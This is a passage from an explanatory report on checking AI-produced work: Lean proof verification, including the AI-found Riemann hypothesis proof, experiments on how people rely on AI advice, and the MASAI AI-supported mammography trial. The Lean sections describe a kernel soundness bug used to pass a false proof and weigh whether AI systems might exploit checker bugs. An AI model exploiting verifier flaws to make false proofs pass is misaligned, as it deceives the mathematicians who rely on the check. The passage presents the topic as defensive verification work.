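The hardest thing to check by machine is whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. It looks right but is false, because Lean's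 natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the statement by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but mistakenly also requires c to be smaller than a. There is then no solution, since cⁿ would have to be larger than aⁿ. The proof takes a few lines and the kernel accepts it, but it doesn't prove Fermat's actual theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

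Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper proves a theorem other than the paper's main one, even though no one has made a mistake. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

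Axioms, the assumptions that a proof uses without proving them, are much easier to check. Lean has three standard ones, which are roughly that two statements count as equal if each implies the other, that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and that when one groups objects by some relation, related objects count as the same. An author can add others, and could even add the Riemann hypothesis and then "prove" it in one line. Authors can also mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an axiom. But a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so both added axioms and gaps are easy to spot.

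The kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", written with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean accepted it, but it was not a valid proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and that anyone who exploited this could prove any statement. He reports that the developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. More worryingly, the "proof" had also passed an older copy of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language. It did so by exploiting the kernel bug together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, which nanoda's developer had already fixed.

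Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argued that independent checkers add little. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught every bug the AI found. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so the post's point about real false proofs still held. But the result suggests that getting past two checkers is much harder than getting past one, at least if the checkers don't share code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

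*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Lean's official kernel, which was written by people, not Claude, checked the proof, so using con-leche to check Claude's other proofs is not circular. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. It covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to produce con-ron, a version in another programming language, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both.

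How much of this protection is necessary depends on whether AI systems try to cheat. The manual recommends its strictest checks both for malicious proofs and for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted. But the stricter checks take so little work that it makes sense to run them anyway.

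### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena listed four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, has nearly 300,000 theorems from over 700 contributors, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

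**Is the formal statement right?** The zeta function takes a complex number s and gives another complex number. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis is that wherever else it is zero, the real part of s is 1/2. Mathlib's version fits in a few lines. Because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, it also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The statement was in print well before Alpöge's proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to fit what they could prove.

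**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people built the whole library without errors, and all of them got the same exported proof file.

A theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis could, in principle, be a different statement. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains the intended statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an exact match.

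To check whether the proof is valid, the communities ran Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers on the exported proof. The export contains only data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how checking went on the first day. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes using 80 threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes using 64. Five of the 175,187 files hit lean4lean's limit on computing steps, then passed when Sutherland raised it. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche.

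Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate series of checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The release contains five theorems, including a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of functions related to zeta. Before running the machine checks, Rubinstein explained each theorem's Lean statement and why it matches the mathematics, and searched the source files for anything that could bring in an unproved assumption. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, and Rubinstein checked its most compact edition as well.

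| | Original proof | Compact proof |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 17 million lines | about 76,000 lines |
| Files that compile | all 175,187 | all 794 |
| Axioms | Lean's three standard ones | Lean's three standard ones |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | accepts every file | accepts every file |
| Further checkers | nanoda accepts | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and a hardened version of Lean's kernel all accept |
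| Date of result | 21 November | 26 November |

For the compact proof, Rubinstein also ran the tool that compares the theorems with a separate file of statements. The comparison and the six kernels together took five hours. Waterloo's computers didn't allow the tool's sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the machine. But Sutherland ran the same check with the sandbox on and got the same result.

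Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose AI found the proof. They published their files and logs, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. Using Claude Code would be a serious weakness if others had to take their word for the results. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, the chance of catching a false step is close to 1 and the effort is a few hours on a large machine.

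The checks don't explain why the theorem is true. Rubinstein is also writing a human-readable account of the proof, with help from three AI systems. The second draft, at 265 pages, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so other mathematicians can rely on the theorem in their own work now, though most will have to wait to learn why it is true.

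### Errors in human proofs

The same method can check proofs that people wrote. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to translate the proof into Lean, which took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. By comparison, Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about stacking spheres, took 20 years of human work for about 500,000 lines.

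Most of the errors Axiom found in the published arguments were small, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the published record were more significant. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, used a different argument that avoided the problem. The experts were right about the classification itself, even though some of their published arguments for it contained errors.

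Formal checking catches AI errors in the same way. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how several independent AI reviews missed gaps in the original arguments. An OpenAI model found them on the second day of translating the paper into Lean, and repaired them. More than a week after the work began, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main Lean theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make. Lean's kernel had accepted the proof because its steps were valid for the weaker theorem.

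Similarly, it is an open question whether the classification is stated correctly in Lean. The statement relies on definitions of all the groups on the list, including 26 exceptional ones. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of such definitions in an AI-generated library, and hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the exceptional groups carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

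That is good evidence that no faulty definition dropped a real simple group from the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that covered more groups than it should would make the claim easier to prove, so somebody has to read the definitions to rule that out.

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, ran into the same problem while connecting the classification to another large body of Lean code. Reviewing what definitions mean is slow and laborious, and people can be tempted to keep building on them as long as the code compiles. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for the resulting buildup of theorems that depend on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Later changes to a library can also alter that meaning. Guu writes that the review, "even when done, can only be trusted". Mathematicians still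 have to rely on other experts, though for a much smaller part of the work than before.

### Software, advice and judgement

Proofs can also show that a program meets its specification. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, an introduction to the language, draws no sharp line between checking a theorem and checking software, because a program's behavior can be described in mathematical terms. Con-leche is a real example, and an unusually convenient one, because its requirement, "never accept a false proof", is short and exact.

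For most software, writing down the requirement is harder. Take a program that compresses files. An obvious specification is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification. The specification must also require files to get smaller, but no program can do this for every file, so someone must decide which kinds of files should shrink and by how much. People will also want the program to be fast. The kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but it can't detect a requirement that was left out.

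The usefulness of such a proof depends largely on how much shorter the specification is than the program. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to agree on a few lines to accept 17 million. A payroll program has to follow tax law, pension rules and individual contracts, so a full specification might be nearly as long as the program and just as easy to get wrong. The standard technique, in which software uses the code and its specification to work out what someone has to prove, also hasn't yet scaled up in proof assistants, according to slides from Lean (2026). Most teams that use AI-written code still rely on tests and human review.

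The office manager's question about the contract is even harder to check this way. A checker could confirm that 90 days before a renewal on 1 March 2027 is 1 December 2026, but someone would first have to supply the 90-day notice period, which the chatbot may have got wrong. Translating the whole contract into Lean wouldn't solve this, because the translator would have to interpret the clause and its amendments, and the kernel couldn't check that interpretation against the English text.

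If the manager asks whether the firm should cancel the subscription, it isn't clear what a correct answer would be. The answer depends on how much the staff will use the software next year and on what else the firm could do with $10,000. Two sensible managers could agree on every fact and still decide differently.

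## Experiments on whether people can tell good AI advice from bad

People who ask an AI tool for advice often have only their own judgement to assess it with, unlike a lawyer who can look up a citation or a mathematician who can run a proof checker. Researchers test whether people rely on such advice appropriately by giving them a mix of right and wrong advice and recording what they do with it. When people have no independent way to check, they often accept right advice only a little more readily than wrong advice. Most of the aids that designers have tried make people more cautious without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

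### Logic puzzles and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people in the United States for a randomised online experiment. Each person answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and used photographs to estimate the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants first answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and answered again. They could earn a small bonus at both stages. A computer chose the advice at random from a prepared set, so bad advice came up about as often as good.

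The advice took one of four forms, and each participant saw only one of them:

- plain advice, with a recommended answer and an explanation;
- the same advice plus a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, meaning words to which the model had given a low probability when it produced them;
- an implied answer, where the advice gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left the reader to work out the conclusion.

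Participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and 46.1% with advice. They would have scored about 50% if they had accepted every piece of advice, and 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. The advice didn't help with the jars, where the average error was 45.7% of the true number before people read the advice and 47.0% afterwards.

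### Switching and holding firm

These scores don't reveal whether people lost marks by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separated the two errors with a pair of measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
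- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Both measures require people to answer once before they see the AI's advice. They exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because keeping that answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on switching and 0% on holding firm, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

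Bo and colleagues adapted these measures with one change. They also counted people as rightly holding firm when both answers were wrong, since switching would have gained nothing. Their results for the LSAT questions were:

| Form of advice | Switched when the advice was better | Held firm when it was no better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
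| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio divides how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. With plain advice, people followed 66% of the good and 56% of the bad, a ratio of only about 1.2.

Highlighting and implied answers both made people hold firm significantly more often. They also seem to have made people ignore more good advice, although those effects could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). The evidence that this one-line reminder works better than the two more elaborate aids is thin. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that in the plain condition twelve times across the two tasks. If those comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5% test by chance nearly half the time.

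No aid significantly improved the ratio for the jars. People could follow the advice partway, such as by moving from 600 to 700 when the AI suggested 800. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, the implied answer raised the rate of holding firm against bad advice from 15% to 43%, but cut the use of good advice from 91% to 67%. People had to finish the sum themselves to find out what the AI recommended, and many probably didn't bother. Highlighting cut the share of people who adopted good advice in full from 47% to 30%.

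Participants also couldn't tell when they had made the wrong decision about the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions than after right ones. Feeling surer after consulting a chatbot therefore isn't a reliable sign that the answer has improved.

### Why less overreliance can mean worse results

An aid that makes people less likely to follow both good and bad advice may help or harm, depending on how common each kind is. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI 40 times, and the AI is right in 30 of these cases and the person in the other 10. The person switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 and keeps their own in 4 of the 10, so they end up right 28 times. After the designer adds a warning, the person switches in only 18 of the 30 and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 10, which lowers the total to 24.

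| | No warning | Warning | Always follow the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 30) | 24 | 18 | 30 |
| Holds firm when the AI is wrong (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Correct answers gained | 24 | 18 | 30 |
| Correct answers lost | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Net gain | 18 | 14 | 20 |

The warning reduced overreliance, since the person now accepts 4 wrong answers instead of 6. But the net gain fell from 18 to 14, because the person also turned down 6 more right answers. If n₁ is the number of cases where only the AI is right and n₂ the number where only the person is right, then

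net gain = n₁ × (share switched) − n₂ × (1 − share held firm)

In the example, both shares moved by 20 percentage points and the AI was right three times as often as the person, so the warning did more harm than good. The warning would have helped if the AI had been wrong more often than right.

Bo and colleagues supplied bad advice about half the time, which favours anything that makes people cautious. If the effects they found with highlighting held in the 40 cases above, people would lose about 4 good answers from the 14-point drop in switching and keep about 2 from the 18-point rise in holding firm.

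The count also treats all errors as equally serious. The warning in the example prevents two bad switches but also six good ones, so it is worth having if a bad switch does more than three times as much harm as a good switch does good. That could easily be true of a drug dose. Bo and colleagues similarly say that designers should choose which error to reduce according to the task, and that avoiding underreliance may become the priority as AI systems overtake people.

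Following the AI every time gives a net gain of 20, which beats the person's own judgement both with and without the warning. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) include this comparison in their measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Their upper limit is what a perfectly rational person could achieve by choosing case by case with the information available. They divide the shortfall from that limit into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

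In the example, the AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and the person without a warning follows it 30 times, so the reliance loss is zero. If the available information were enough to tell when the AI is right, a perfect chooser would gain 30, so the shortfall of 12 is all discrimination loss. With the warning, the person follows the AI only 22 times. Even perfect choices could then gain no more than 22, so the warning creates a reliance loss of 8.

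Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse an LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because they led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning could have done little for these people, who needed help telling which advice was bad.

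A second reanalysis covered an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly when to follow it would barely have beaten always following it. Telling people how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than showing them a heat map of the words behind its verdict. A single accuracy figure doesn't identify the reviews that the AI gets wrong, but it may help people weigh the AI against their own confidence, which differs from review to review.

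### Explanations and source links

Schemmer and colleagues also used fake hotel reviews. They gave 199 people 16 reviews each, with advice from an older kind of text classifier. It was normally 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half its advice was wrong. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Without highlights, people switched to the classifier's answer in 29.6% of the cases where switching helped and about 28% of those where it hurt. With highlights, they switched in 38.9% of the cases where it helped, and they kept their own right answers against wrong advice almost as often as the other group (69.5% against 71.9%). Discernment therefore improved, though the gain was statistically borderline. Even with highlights, final accuracy was only 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

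Other explanations have made advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) scored several styles of explanation on the same two measures. People switched to right advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based only on features of the case. But people who saw examples held firm against wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. That drop is likely between 1% and about 25%, so it could be trivial or serious.

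A chatbot's explanation is usually an argument for its answer, not an account of how it reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such arguments, along with links to sources, on 308 people. They chose factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They used AI tools from 2024 to prepare right and wrong answers, and half the answers that people saw were wrong. The first two columns below give the share of participants who ended up with the correct answer. The last two give what the average would be for tools that are right more or less often, if people reacted in the same way.

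| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Tool right 50% of the time | Tool right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% | 45% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% | 48% | 72% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% | 53% | 69% |
| All three | 80% | 23% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore see links to accurate, relevant sources as a promising way to encourage appropriate reliance.

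However, as the last column shows, people who see only explanations would do better than people who see only sources if the tool were right 90% of the time, because there would be far fewer wrong answers to resist. The two groups would score the same if the tool were right about 75% of the time. With the 90% tool, anyone who accepted every answer would score 90%, well above all four groups. On questions where people know little and the tool is usually right, their main mistake would be underreliance. But somebody who needs to catch a particular error can't do so by accepting every answer.

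Source links also helped less than they could have, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source reached the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people who open sources and people who don't. People spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they didn't.

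People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent). For example, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who looks only for contradictions will miss most errors.

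An AI tool's explanation can also make people worse at a check they would otherwise do quite well. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge details that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation from a second AI.

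| Supporting material | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Share of AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 72% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 65% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 87% |

The accuracy figures are similar, and the differences aren't statistically significant. But combined with the acceptance rates, they imply that people with the AI explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, compared with about 75% for people with the full article and about 80% for those with the three paragraphs. The explanation group made up for this by accepting nearly every right answer. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see a faster process of about the same quality and not notice that its reviewers now missed most of the errors.

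However, the experiment put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given, though it sometimes objected anyway. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped people more. The three paragraphs also worked less well for summaries and lists, where the evidence may be spread across the whole article.

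Newer work suggests that explanations still do little to help people spot wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2 to 4 percentage points, but this isn't evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations more felt they relied on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence more felt they relied on the AI less. These are correlations, so it isn't clear whether using the evidence made people sceptical or whether they used it because they were already sceptical.

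Explanations are most likely to help when they make checking an answer easier than doing the task. A line drawn through a maze is easy to follow, but checking a paragraph that defends an LSAT answer takes about as much thought as answering the question. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the retrieved paragraphs reduced the work of finding the evidence and left the judgement to the reader.

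### Hedged wording, highlights and forced thinking

People respond strongly to how confident an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I would answer it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When it hedged in the first person, they had less confidence in it and agreed with it less.

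Such wording can improve discernment only if the tool hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. A tool that hedges every answer works like the warning in the worked example, and one that sounds certain of everything encourages people to accept its mistakes. It is better to match the wording to the model's own measured confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that this narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

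Highlighting is meant to give the same information word by word, and the evidence on it conflicts. Bo and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve discernment, and participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. But Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found that colour-coded highlighting helped people using an AI search tool detect its errors and make better decisions. The tasks may explain the difference, since shoppers comparing cars can look up a highlighted figure, whereas the mistake in an LSAT argument may lie in the reasoning rather than in any single word. A word can also have a low probability only because the model could have phrased the same point differently.

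Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer, or make them wait or ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people making decisions about nutrition with AI suggestions. The functions reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, but people were less satisfied, and how much they benefited depended on how motivated they were to think. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason to leave such features out.

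Thinking first doesn't fully solve the problem. Everyone in Bo's experiment had to do it, but the group given plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice. Fogliato and colleagues had some participants predict whether a defendant would be arrested again before seeing an AI's prediction, and showed others the AI's prediction straight away. The two groups' accuracy didn't clearly differ.

### Doubting, checking and deciding

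These experiments mostly record what people finally did with the advice, which may not show at which step they went wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies published between 2021 and 2026 and separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, since people can check an answer without finding the error. A person may doubt an answer but use it anyway because checking is too much trouble, or reject it on a hunch. The review's table of 18 studies lists reliance as a focus of all of them, verification as a focus of six and scepticism as a focus of only two.

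General warnings are the easiest aid for an organisation to add, but Blanchard and colleagues find the evidence for them weak and mixed. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how much of its advice medical students took when making diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that a message about AI's unreliability made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. These warnings may fail because they apply equally to every answer, so they give people no reason to check one answer rather than another.

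Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions in three kinds of task, and people became better at spotting errors and at deciding when to rely on the system. For the office manager, such a description would be a note that the chatbot often misreads contracts with amendments. Somebody has to test the tool before writing the description, which may be out of date once the supplier changes the model.

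People can also make mistakes before they have any advice to judge. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what kind of care to seek. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

| | Models alone | People with a model |
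|---|---|---|
| Relevant conditions identified | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Right kind of care chosen | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group, although the model alone scored 94.9% when given complete information. Blanchard and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the interaction. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out what matters in the reply, neither of which is required when a researcher gives the model the full case. The percentages are dated, and today's models may ask better questions. Even so, for a member of the public deciding how much to rely on a chatbot, the relevant record is how well similar people do when using it, not how well the model does alone.

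### What short online tasks leave out

Bo's participants typically finished in under ten minutes and earned base pay of $1.28 plus an average bonus of seven cents. They had little reason to work hard at a difficult question, and somebody with $10,000 at stake might take more care. They also knew they were in an experiment about AI advice, which may have made them warier than usual. These two effects would bias the results in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which is stronger.

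Expertise might help people spot bad AI advice, but it doesn't reliably protect them from it. Incorrect AI suggestions have misled experienced radiologists, and AI agents have steered security analysts towards wrong conclusions.

Bo and colleagues also asked participants, who couldn't put follow-up questions to the AI, not to consult anything else. These restrictions isolate judgement by removing verification, but an office worker can usually check an answer by opening the contract or asking a colleague. The experiments that gave participants sources are closer to real work, though someone had already found the relevant material and put it next to the answer.

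Many of the errors were artificial. Irons and colleagues asked a model for "plausible but incorrect answers", and Kim and colleagues asked one to argue for the wrong side. Ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice if they come with odd details or gaps, or harder if a strong model fails only on questions its users can't judge. Findings about how people respond to a confident wrong answer will probably still apply to newer models, but the balance between good and bad advice will change, and the worked example shows how much that balance matters.

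The largest omission in these experiments is long-term use. People who use a tool every day for the same kind of work can find out which of its answers were wrong and adjust. Participants in the hotel-review experiment got feedback on two practice reviews and none on the sixteen that counted, and those in Bo's experiment saw only four pieces of advice in all, so they had no record on which to base their reliance. Longer use could also make things worse. Bo and colleagues expect that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, so even the one aid that seemed to work on the LSAT questions may stop working with regular use.

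## Breast screening with AI: reliance set by measured performance

A breast screening programme can build the long record that those experiments lacked. Radiologists read thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) a year, and cancer registries later record many of the cancers they missed. MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, used such records to test a procedure in which an AI system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's images.

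### How the score decided who read the images

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so the researchers ran a trial that kept the second reading only where cancer was most likely.

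After each mammogram, a computer assigned the woman at random to standard double reading or to the AI procedure, which had four steps:

1. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. Its scale was meant to put about a tenth of women at each score.
2. One radiologist read the images if the score was 1 to 9, and two read them if it was 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists had instructions to look at the images without the marks first.
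4. The system flagged roughly the top 1% of scores separately. Radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist made every final decision and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The software failed to produce a score for 0.7% of women in the AI group, and their images went to two radiologists as usual.

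### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The figures on workload and false alarms are from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | AI procedure | Standard double reading |
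|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower in the AI group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

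An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women showed a 44.3% cut in readings, and the figure for the whole trial is 44.2%. Lång and colleagues didn't measure the time saved, but they estimated that the interim cut would spare one radiologist 4.6 months of reading, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but only 11 fewer were found between screenings. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the difference of 65 probably reflects cancers in the control group that hadn't been found by the end of follow-up. Finding such cancers early may save lives, but some would never have caused harm, and women with those get treatment they don't need.

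The types of cancer found are encouraging on this point. Hernström and colleagues report 58 more small invasive tumours in the AI group, and no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds will help settle the question, because if screening with AI simply finds cancers sooner, there should be fewer to find next time. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's three reports don't cover overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

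### What a non-inferiority trial can establish

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether screening with AI was worse than standard screening by more than a margin fixed in advance, whereas most trials test whether a new procedure is better. The designers set the margin at 20% more cancers between screenings. The control group had 17.6 such cancers per 10,000 women, so the margin allows about 3.5 more.

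The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The whole interval is below the 20% limit, so the AI procedure narrowly passed.

A large increase in missed cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces missed cancers or that the two procedures are equally good. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

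The result also does not show whether 20% was the right margin. Lång and colleagues set it by weighing missed cancers against radiologists' workload. A programme with plenty of radiologists could reasonably set a stricter one.

### Who decided how much to rely on the AI

No radiologist in the AI group had to decide whether the software was good enough to replace a second reading. The programme had decided that for everyone by choosing the threshold. The interim results show what the score told it:

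| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer | Time for one radiologist to read that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 17 minutes |

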